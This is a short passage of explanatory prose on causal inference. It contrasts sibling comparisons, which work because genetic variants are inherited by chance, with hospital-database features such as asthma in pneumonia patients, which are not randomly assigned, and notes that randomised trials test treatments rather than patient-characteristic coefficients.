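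Comparison within families works because chance determines which genetic variants each sibling inherits, even when siblings share a home. Most features in a hospital database aren't assigned by chance in this way, including whether a pneumonia patient has asthma or a liver patient is young. The nearest equivalent is a randomised trial, but that would test the treatment rather than the coefficients for the patients' own characteristics.
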